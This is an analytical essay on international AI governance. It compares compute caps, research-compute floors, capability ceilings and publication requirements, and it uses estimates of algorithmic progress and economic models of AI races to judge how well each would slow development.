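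Like any equal cap, this one would restrain only the companies large enough to reach it, and the others could catch up. Companies would also keep learning from one another's published work, so governments might need to cap the industry as a whole too.

Some people would ban new data centres. felipecalerof opposes this because it would restrict ordinary uses of AI as much as research, and would also affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk.

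### Reserving compute for customers and safety

AI Futures Project proposes controlling the share of compute that goes to research, rather than the total amount of compute. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. At most 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable. The group suggests raising the required customer share to 100 per cent as an emergency pause, which would stop all training.

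Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of their chips for customers lets them keep earning money from those they can't use for research. But a company could get around this rule by selling a friendly firm access to its model. The firm would generate training data and sell it back. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

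Another weakness of the safety share is that safety research often makes models more capable too. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The group would make companies publish the results and most of the code, rather than ask auditors to separate safety research from capability research. A company could still use its safety share for capability research, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

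This solution is incomplete, because companies might keep their best methods secret by avoiding them in safety experiments, and would then learn less about their most advanced models. The group would allow some exceptions and start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. In its modelling, the group assumes that a full 25 per cent share would help capability research about as much as another 5 per cent of direct spending.

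A limit on shares also weakens as companies buy more chips. In Gan's model, rival developers normally put half their compute into capability research, so a limit of 5 per cent would cut that compute to a tenth. A company that then doubled its total compute every year would return to its original amount of research compute in a little over three years. AI Futures Project argues that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather gain that time later, when the dangers are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. Governments would therefore have to tighten the limit as capability rose.

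### Using compute to decide which models to test

A compute threshold can also trigger duties such as testing, instead of capping training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train a larger one. California's law SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models it regulates. Both thresholds are higher than MIRI's proposed limit, and neither law bans training above them.

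*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement between states, called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who exceeded a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could then halt development if it found the risks unacceptable.

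The threshold matters less if models above it must be tested than if they are banned. If it is too low, some harmless models go through unnecessary tests, whereas a ban at the same level would prevent anyone from building them. Governments can therefore set a cautious threshold for testing with much less harm than under a ban.

A halt depends on tests, and capability is difficult to measure. The halt may also come too late. MIRI prefers a ban because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Auditors could test a model at intervals during training, but this would work only if dangerous abilities appeared gradually enough for the auditors to notice.

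National laws of this kind also have limited reach. Aguirre objects that the EU's law can keep a dangerous system off the European market but can't stop a company from developing it elsewhere, and that it exempts military AI. A treaty could close both gaps if the main AI powers joined and agreed to include their armed forces.

Aguirre would combine compute limits with legal liability. Companies would be liable for any harm caused by systems that are at once highly capable, highly general and able to act on their own, even if the companies were not negligent. He expects his compute cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, but thinks it is too high to stop every dangerous system short of superintelligence.

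### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, has the fullest combination of compute and capability limits. The group recommends this course to governments but does not expect them to follow it. In the scenario, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the plan in their write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators. The United States and China would first make a deal to prevent a sudden acceleration in AI research, and other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips would join later. Each government would regulate its own companies, and chip tracking would let the other governments check what those companies were doing.

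Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then spot unsafe work, and lagging companies could catch up by using the leaders' methods.

Plan A starts mainly with rules about inputs and research, and adds a capability ceiling later. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop at a chosen capability level, where AI systems outperform the best human experts at nearly all mental work. They would use these systems to help work out how to control even smarter ones. If that problem remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

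Even with a ceiling, the number of AI systems could keep growing and transform the economy very quickly. Plan A would therefore have countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year through a "cap-and-trade" system for compute, in which governments fix a total and companies trade permits to use part of it. felipecalerof is sceptical of such systems for AI, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a FLOP in frontier research is more dangerous than one in a start-up. This objection is weaker against Plan A, because its permits are meant to slow economic change, and the ceiling is meant to hold back dangerous models. Since chips would keep accumulating, the plan would also have countries destroy new data centres if the deal collapsed.

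Publishing research is the most disputed part of the plan, and MIRI would do nearly the opposite. One commenter on the scenario's announcement fears that researchers will discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on data centres would no longer help. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and have American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and either could use it in secret. A member of AI Futures Project added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to impose them.

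Which side is right depends largely on how much compute the next important improvements will need. If they work only on large clusters, publishing them adds little danger, because governments are already watching those clusters. If they work on a few ordinary machines, publication can't be undone. One commenter thinks that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large-scale compute, which favours publication, but a single improvement that doesn't need it could still defeat the plan.

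Another commenter proposes a variant that would rely less on suppressing new methods. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on methods continue, expecting it to slow down because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but offers no calculation to support the figure. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

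## How far does a compute cap slow capability growth?

Because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, a training run just under a cap of 10^25 FLOP would produce a stronger model next year than it would today. How long the cap limits capability depends mainly on how fast efficiency rises. Published estimates of that increase range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

### Where the estimates come from

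The most frequently quoted figure is 3x a year, from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well each one predicted text to its size, training data and date. Gains at that rate multiply to about 22,000x over the whole period. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out whatever developers add afterwards. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later conceded that this assumption is false and that correcting for it might make the growth up to nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year.

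Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x. Using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, they scored 179 models on the basis of 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, and there was enough data for only three families, all made by Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about 6 times less compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The three families separately give reductions of about 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1x, which would mean no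 reduction, to 50x.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the author looked up the smallest amount of compute with which anyone had yet reached that score, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate of decline across the scores is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x. But the rates for single scores range from 2x to 30,000x, and some are based on only two models.

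Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 6x estimate, objected that results this scattered make the method unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on tests. But he agreed that 3x is too low for what MIRI was measuring. Despite disagreeing about the method, he and MIRI's author then made fairly similar forecasts about a September 2025 DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's author expected someone to match its score a year later with a twentieth of the compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth.

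### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figures are so high partly because they measure how quickly developers learn to reproduce a known capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than building something new because a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs, may learn some of the leader's methods, and at least knows that the goal is reachable.

The gain at the frontier is harder to measure because nobody has tried using the methods of, say, 2012 with a modern budget. Instead, researchers usually train a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolate. The frontier rate is probably lower than the catch-up rate. But if extra compute does less and less for the largest models, better methods could be worth a great deal to the leader.

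The designers of a treaty have to account for both the catch-up rate, which determines how soon someone could rebuild an existing model under the cap, and the frontier rate, which determines how quickly the best model improves after that. The catch-up rate matters most if the existing model is already dangerous.

### How long a cap would take to wear off

Suppose the largest training runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP when a treaty caps them at 10^25, a cut by a factor of 50. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, a model trained at the cap will match the pre-treaty models after ln 50 / ln g years. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty.

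| Yearly gain | Source | Years to recover with a cap of 10^25 | Years to recover with a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ho's best guess, including training after the first stage, is 10x a year, with a likely range of 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, the 10^25 cap would wear off in 1.7 years. Across his likely range, it would take between one year and almost six.

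Lowering the cap tenfold gains about two years at the slowest rate in the table, but only about half a year at the fastest. A very low cap is therefore a poor substitute for slower research. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3x a year. Combined with a 3x yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of training a model of given capability to about a quarter each year.

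If a treaty let people keep using existing models, the best available model would stay roughly the same until models trained at the cap caught up with it. Capability would then rise again, but more slowly than before, because developers could still improve their methods but could no longer add compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, five times the compute adds 0.27 units and a year of improvement in methods adds 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year that the best models actually gained.

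On these figures, holding compute constant would cut yearly capability growth by a little under half. This estimate is also very uncertain, as Ho and colleagues put growth at constant compute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the current pace.

All of these calculations assume that efficiency would keep rising at its old rate under a cap. It may rise more slowly, because developers discover better methods by running experiments, which need compute.

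### Whether a cap would slow research as well

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several uses of compute that could hold research back, including experiments, running the AI models that help with research, and training the final model. A cap on the size of each training run directly limits only the training of the final model, and it might free chips for the other two uses. A company that can no longer spend 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one model could instead run fifty full-sized tests at 10^25 FLOP each. A cap on a company's total research compute, such as the one felipecalerof proposes, would limit all three uses.

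The best evidence that research would continue under a compute cap comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI. He listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken. About half would still have been possible if developers were limited to eight H100 chips and the amount of compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one eight-chip machine. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute, because they made the same calculations run faster. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

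His count includes only published experiments. It leaves out failures, and often the later tests that showed an idea still worked in a large model, so the innovations took more compute than he counted. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also been growing by about 2.5x a year, and would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if that trend continued. A cap at that level might then start to slow research. But researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully, by stopping unpromising experiments sooner and looking for ideas that take little compute to test.

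*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to expect a larger slowdown. The researchers trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency, and together they raised it by less than 10x, far below 22,000x.

They attribute much of the difference to scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8x to 29x as the models got larger. When they extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured in logarithms, came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. If they are right, much of what looked like a steady supply of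 new ideas was a few ideas becoming more useful as computers grew, and a cap would stop that growth in scale.

The effect on the recovery time could be very large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved 20x in about ten years, or roughly 1.35x a year. At that rate, recovering a factor of 50 would take 13 years. This is an extreme case, since a run at 10^25 FLOP is a billion times larger and nobody has measured how fast methods improve at a constant budget of that size. Their experiments also stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, which makes the extrapolation long, and left out most of the gains from better data and from teaching models to reason.

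Data may be the larger omission. At 10x a year, the gap between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a factor of a million in under six years, and Ho doubts that changes in design could explain it. He thinks developers gained much of it by filtering their training text and by having models write new text aimed at the tasks that matter. He also points out that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests. Chinese developers have also had some success in using better methods to make up for a shortage of chips. A cap on training runs would do little to slow this kind of progress.

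Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily researchers can make up for missing compute. When σ is close to 0, the two inputs are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so halving the compute roughly halves the output however many researchers a company hires. When σ is 1 and the inputs matter equally, halving the compute cuts output by about 29 per cent, and doubling the number of researchers restores it. When σ is above 1, substitution is easier still.

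*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models, the estimate is about 0, and even a huge supply of AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. If experiments can be smaller, the estimate implies that compute is much easier to replace. The data on wages and research compute are too poor to show which assumption is right.

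Even the version with σ near 0 does not show that a cap on single runs would work. Under such a cap, the largest permitted model stops growing, and the experiments needed to test ideas for it stop getting bigger. A company that kept buying chips could therefore run more of them every year. If the underlying rates are accurate, the recovery times in the table are about right for a cap on runs, although the payoff from scale would disappear. They are probably too short for a strict cap on total research compute, but nobody knows by how much.

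### Ways around a cap on training runs

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers used it to teach models to reason at length before answering, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute. Today's best models already include that gain, but a cap that counted only pre-training would leave developers free to look for similar gains. A cap on all the compute that goes into a model would cover reinforcement learning, as would a cap on a company's research compute.

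Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, which a cap on training doesn't cover. MIRI argues in its post on catch-up that the expense would seldom stop anyone, citing a study in which models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replies that the cost matters for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that if dangerous results needed very large amounts of compute, they might be possible only in big data centres that governments already monitored. Aguirre's limit on how fast a finished system may run would cover the largest uses, but not a model running on a few chips for a long time.

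Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that distillation and better methods could each raise a model's performance while keeping it under a compute threshold. But distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it helps developers under a cap catch up with older models more than pass them. A model's compute count usually leaves out the compute used by the stronger model. A wider cap could include at least the compute used to produce the training examples, and a separate rule could forbid developers from training on other models' outputs.

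A company could also replace one large training run with many smaller ones, either as experiments or to build a set of specialised models. Only a cap on the company's total compute would limit this. Or it could train a single model across several sites, each small enough to escape notice. That would violate any cap that counted the compute for the whole model, so the difficulty would be detecting it.

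A compute cap doesn't stop researchers from using good ideas that need very little compute. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. MIRI's list of approved techniques would contain only methods from before the agreement, which is in effect an attempt to bring the yearly gain down to 1x, meaning no gain.

Even so, a cap may be worth having. One blogger used to suspect that developers would respond to a limit on training compute by building systems out of smaller modules, and that most people would then believe there was a pause while capabilities grew at 95 per cent of their former pace. The blogger is now more confident that a limit would slow progress somewhat, and supports modest limits on how fast training compute may grow, as long as everyone understands that they are only a stopgap. That seems reasonable,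 because in the figures above compute accounts for nearly half of the growth and estimates of the rest vary enormously.

### Limiting research compute or the models that do research

Once AI systems do most of the research, which models a company is allowed to use may matter more than how many chips it has. AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to compare two of its proposals, the compute floors (minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research) and the nine-month lag rule. In the simulation, the floors take effect when AI can fully automate programming.

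Compared with the floors, the lag rule allowed faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

As a simplified example, suppose that without limits, three equal advances in capability would take 12, 6 and then 3 months, because each new model speeds up research. Floors that halved the speed of research would add 12, 6 and 3 months, so more than half of the added time would come during the first advance. A nine-month lag would do little at first, because a nine-month-old model would be less than one advance behind the newest. By the end, a nine-month-old model would be two advances behind, and companies would be doing research with models much weaker than their best.

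AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late, which favours the lag rule, but it also sees a case for gaining time earlier. If companies can't protect their models from theft, keeping those models weak for longer leaves less for rivals to steal or copy.

The comparison depends on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which come from two members' median forecasts. The lag rule's advantage would be smaller if AI sped up research less than assumed. If compute were the main bottleneck, the floors would slow research more than they do in the simulation, and having stronger AIs do the research would matter less.

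## Do developers still have reason to race under each kind of limit?

Coming first would be just as valuable under a compute cap that halved everyone's speed. The first company with a fully automated AI researcher could still expect to win the most customers, and the first country to have one could expect a military advantage. A developer that could gain a few weeks by shortening its safety tests would therefore have as much reason to do so as before. But under a capability ceiling, a developer that has reached the limit gains nothing by hurrying, because it isn't allowed to build anything more capable. This is probably the best argument for limiting capabilities instead of compute.

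Some supporters of compute caps seem to accept that a cap would not end the race by itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty whose main provision is a ban on training above a compute threshold, but the treaty also includes a separate commitment to avoid an AI arms race, which would hardly be needed if the cap were enough.

The argument is less clear for rival states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a factor for how fierce the rivalry is. If that factor is 1 and both countries give up ten points of capability, neither becomes less secure. But either country could gain ten points of security by secretly keeping its own ten. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does,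 even though both would be safer if neither broke it. The formula is the same whether the deal limits chips or test scores. A country that secretly passes a capability ceiling gains as much security as one that gets equally far by breaking a compute cap, so a ceiling forbids further progress without removing the incentive to pursue it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

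A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

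se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Teams take full precautions if μ, the spread in capability, is larger than en. Below that threshold, safety for two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 is μ/2. With a spread of 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If the spread narrows to 0.5, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. A small cut in safety is much more likely to decide who wins when teams are close in capability, because the abler team usually wins anyway when they differ a lot.

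Teams take more care when they are less hostile to each other. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk from 75 to 50 per cent at the narrow spread, and from 25 per cent to zero at the wide spread. Adding a third hostile team would instead raise the risk at the wide spread from 25 to 50 per cent.

Knowledge makes things worse, as the paper's formulas show for two hostile teams:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, spread of 1.5 | Risk of disaster, spread of 0.5 |
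|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 75% |
| Only its own | 50% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 83% |

This complicates any agreement that relies on inspection, because inspectors would tell rivals how close they are. However, the teams in this model choose once and can't make promises or respond to what others do, so information can only show them how close the race is. Under an agreement, it would also show them whether the others were keeping their word. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

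### When a compute cap brings rivals closer

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss compute caps, so this example is an inference from their model. Suppose Alder has 200,000 chips for research and Birch has 100,000, and they are otherwise similar. An equal cap of 80,000 chips removes Alder's advantage. That narrows the gap between the companies and gives both more reason to cut corners. A rule that halved everyone's chips would leave Alder with twice as many as Birch, so it would do less to narrow the gap.

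An equal compute cap can also widen the gap between developers. If Birch has much better methods and Alder has made up for it with more chips, the two may be level until the cap removes Alder's extra chips and puts Birch ahead. A limit on only the developer that is behind, such as American export controls on chips for China, would normally widen the gap too.

The incentive to race also depends on how much a developer can gain by skimping on safety, and some input limits raise that gain sharply. In Gan's baseline, a developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research, so moving the safety share to capability would give it 10 per cent more compute for capability. Under the compute floors suggested by AI Futures Project, a company that passed off capability work as safety research could add 25 per cent to the 5 per cent it is permitted for capability,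 giving it six times as much. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so capability research would go about 5 per cent faster in the first case and nearly 150 per cent faster in the second.

The floors forbid this, and companies would have to publish their safety research. But the tighter the limit on capability research, the more a company gains from making that research hard to distinguish from safety research, and the better its auditors need to be.

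### How a spending limit can raise spending

A cap can even increase the total effort that goes into a contest. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale studied two lobbyists who compete for a government favour. The one who spends more wins, and neither gets any money back. Suppose the favour is worth 10 to the strong lobbyist and 4 to the weak one.

Without a cap, the weak lobbyist is so likely to be outspent that it spends nothing 60 per cent of the time. On average, the weak lobbyist spends 0.8 and the strong one spends 2, for a total of 2.8. The strong lobbyist wins 80 per cent of the time.

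If neither lobbyist may spend more than 1.9, the weak one can match its rival. An even chance at a prize worth 4 is worth 2 to it, slightly more than the 1.9 it has to pay, so both spend 1.9 and the total rises to 3.8. A cap of 1.4 brings the total back to 2.8, and a lower cap brings it below that. Caps between 2 and 4 leave average spending the same as with no cap.

Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could have the same effect and "shorten the expected time to innovation". They don't discuss AI, so it is again an inference that a mild compute cap could draw a discouraged laggard back into the race. The danger grows with the number of laggards. If the prize were worth 3.6 to a third competitor, all three would find it worthwhile to spend the maximum under a cap of 1.1, for a total of 3.3. With only two competitors, the same cap would cut total spending to 2.2.

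The result depends on particular assumptions, though. If the prize is worth the same to both rivals, a cap never raises expected total spending, and a cap below half the prize's value lowers it. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006) found that when the politician already prefers one side, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* concludes that a lower cap may raise actual spending in a particular contest but always lowers expected total spending.

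In the original example with two rivals, any cap more than 30 per cent below the stronger rival's average spending reduces total spending. A treaty that cut the largest training runs by a factor of 50 would probably set a cap far below the range where caps raise spending. Che and Gale's result is therefore a better argument against mild caps on unequal rivals than against compute caps in general. The model also leaves out safety, so higher spending need not mean less care.

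### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan distinguishes two reasons for AI companies to go too fast. There is a commercial prize for arriving early, and a catastrophe would hurt every company, so each one ignores most of the danger its own speed creates.

In the model, delay reduces the hazard by giving safety research more time. Three companies choosing one speed together would keep slowing down as long as another month's delay cut the total hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A company choosing its own speed in the race slows down only if the month's delay cuts it by at least 8.3 per cent. Of those 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 comes from the same discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the hazard to the other two companies, and about 7.5 from the chance to win the prize.

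| Rule or situation | Compute for capability research | Months to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common limit that delays arrival by 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common limit of 5% | 5% | 33 | 40% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common limit that is best for the companies jointly | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

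A common limit of 5 per cent on capability research, the most that AI Futures Project's floors would allow, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, even though the prize is as large as before. An input limit can therefore do a lot of good, but it doesn't remove the reason to race. Every company would still gain by breaking the limit, so somebody has to enforce it for as long as it lasts. If a single company adopted the limit voluntarily, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 65 per cent.

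Gan doesn't model a capability ceiling. In the closest case, where speed earns no prize, the companies slow down almost completely of their own accord. A ceiling that everybody believed in might have a similar effect near the limit.

How much of the race the prize explains depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. He set the strength of the contest to make racing companies put half their compute into capability research, so a large role for the prize is partly built in. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap between the chance of catastrophe in a race and the chance under the best common limit. Removing it after making each company count all the harm its own research causes closes only 39 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, the two figures would be 69 and 20 per cent.

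Rules about safety alone help much less in the model. If every company had to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety but could go as fast as it liked, all three would put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 per cent. Companies also race harder when they have more rivals. Two companies would put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three would put in 50 per cent, and four 95 per cent, the most the model allows.

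### When rivals would rather slow down

All of this assumes that the winner of the race would benefit from winning. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that if a dangerous AI would probably destroy its own builder, nobody has a reason to build it. She compares this to eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty. On this view, companies race towards such a system only by mistake, or because they care more about a chance of success soon than about harm later.

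*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a number, W. If the race ends without disaster, the winning country gets 1 and the losing country gets 1 − W. When W is 0, it makes no difference who wins. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing, as with maximum enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals must race is about the size of W and the chance of disaster.

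*Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without any agreement. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and a firm at full speed advances at speed 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

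If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level in the race will never settle into a safe pace. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, racing forever no longer makes sense for them. Between these cutoffs, they may either race forever or settle into a safe pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

One example in the paper has a risk of 0.9, so either outcome is possible. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then slow down too, slowing down is the better choice. If the rival would keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 and racing 0.3448, so the firm races for a gain of less than 2 per cent. An agreement might be enough to persuade the firm to slow down just by changing what each firm expects of the other.

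The paper doesn't consider a cap on inputs, but its formulas suggest that one would weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a cap lowers the top speed from 1 to 0.75 while safety research continues at 0.5. Capability then outpaces safety by 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, both cutoffs halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. Two firms facing a risk of 0.6, which could have raced forever before the cap, would now do better to slow down. A cap that lowered the top speed to 0.5 without slowing safety research would stop capability from growing faster than safety. The prize stays the same under an input cap, but a firm gains less by running the same risk for another month.

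### Racing to a ceiling, and around it

A ceiling on capabilities gives developers no reason to slow down before they reach it. In the peaceful outcome of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the trailing firm still races at full speed until it catches up, and the leader sometimes races some way beyond the safe level before stopping to wait. Developers might also hurry to finish models before a treaty took effect, especially if they expected negotiators to set the ceiling at the level of the best existing model.

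The gain from reaching a ceiling first is limited, however, because other developers soon reach it too. In the earlier example, Alder had reached a ceiling of 170 points and Birch was about eleven weeks behind. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, while an eleven-week lead multiplies them by only about 1.2. Alder would still benefit from an eleven-week lead, but it has less reason to take large risks to get it.

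Once all developers reach the capability ceiling, they may compete on whatever the agreed tests don't measure, much as states under naval and missile treaties competed on weapons the treaties didn't cover. Some of this competition would be harmless, such as making models cheaper or more pleasant to use. But a company might also make a model better at managing thousands of copies of itself, if the tests didn't measure that. Keeping some tests private, as AI Futures Project suggests, wouldn't help with an ability that nobody had thought to test.

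Companies would also work on methods and stockpile chips to prepare for when the ceiling rises. Under OpenAI's rising limits, each increase could start a new race. A permanent ceiling would prevent this if people believed it would last.

What developers believe about each other matters just as much while the ceiling is in force. If Birch suspects that Alder has secretly gone past 170, its old reasons to race return, whether or not the suspicion is true. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability between states depends on what their leaders believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace when they can hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can build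 a bigger lead before anyone responds.

A ceiling could be especially dangerous if it fails, because by then it has brought rivals to the same level of capability. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take no precautions when the spread in capability is close to zero. A ceiling may therefore keep the race very calm while it holds but make it very reckless if it breaks. An equal compute cap has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since differences in skill and methods remain.

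### Making a lead worth less

An agreement can also directly reduce what a developer gains by winning the race. AI Futures Project's Plan A would do this partly by requiring companies to publish their research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would also let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. AI Futures Project expects transparency to make companies less keen to advance capabilities, presumably because rivals would share the benefit.

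Gan's model strongly supports this idea in its ideal form, where every company publishes every discovery immediately. No company could then get ahead, and the prize would no longer depend on speed. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it created. The three companies would slow down as much as under the best common limit, to an average of 0.06 per cent of compute, without anyone ordering them to.

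This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that close races are the most dangerous, because they assume that a tiny lead wins everything, and under full publication no company has a lead. The risky case is partial publication, where companies publish most of their work but keep back the few ideas that could put them slightly ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies would publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

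Publication fits well with a compute limit, because the limit slows everyone down and publication makes it less rewarding to cheat.

### More time, and a prize out of reach

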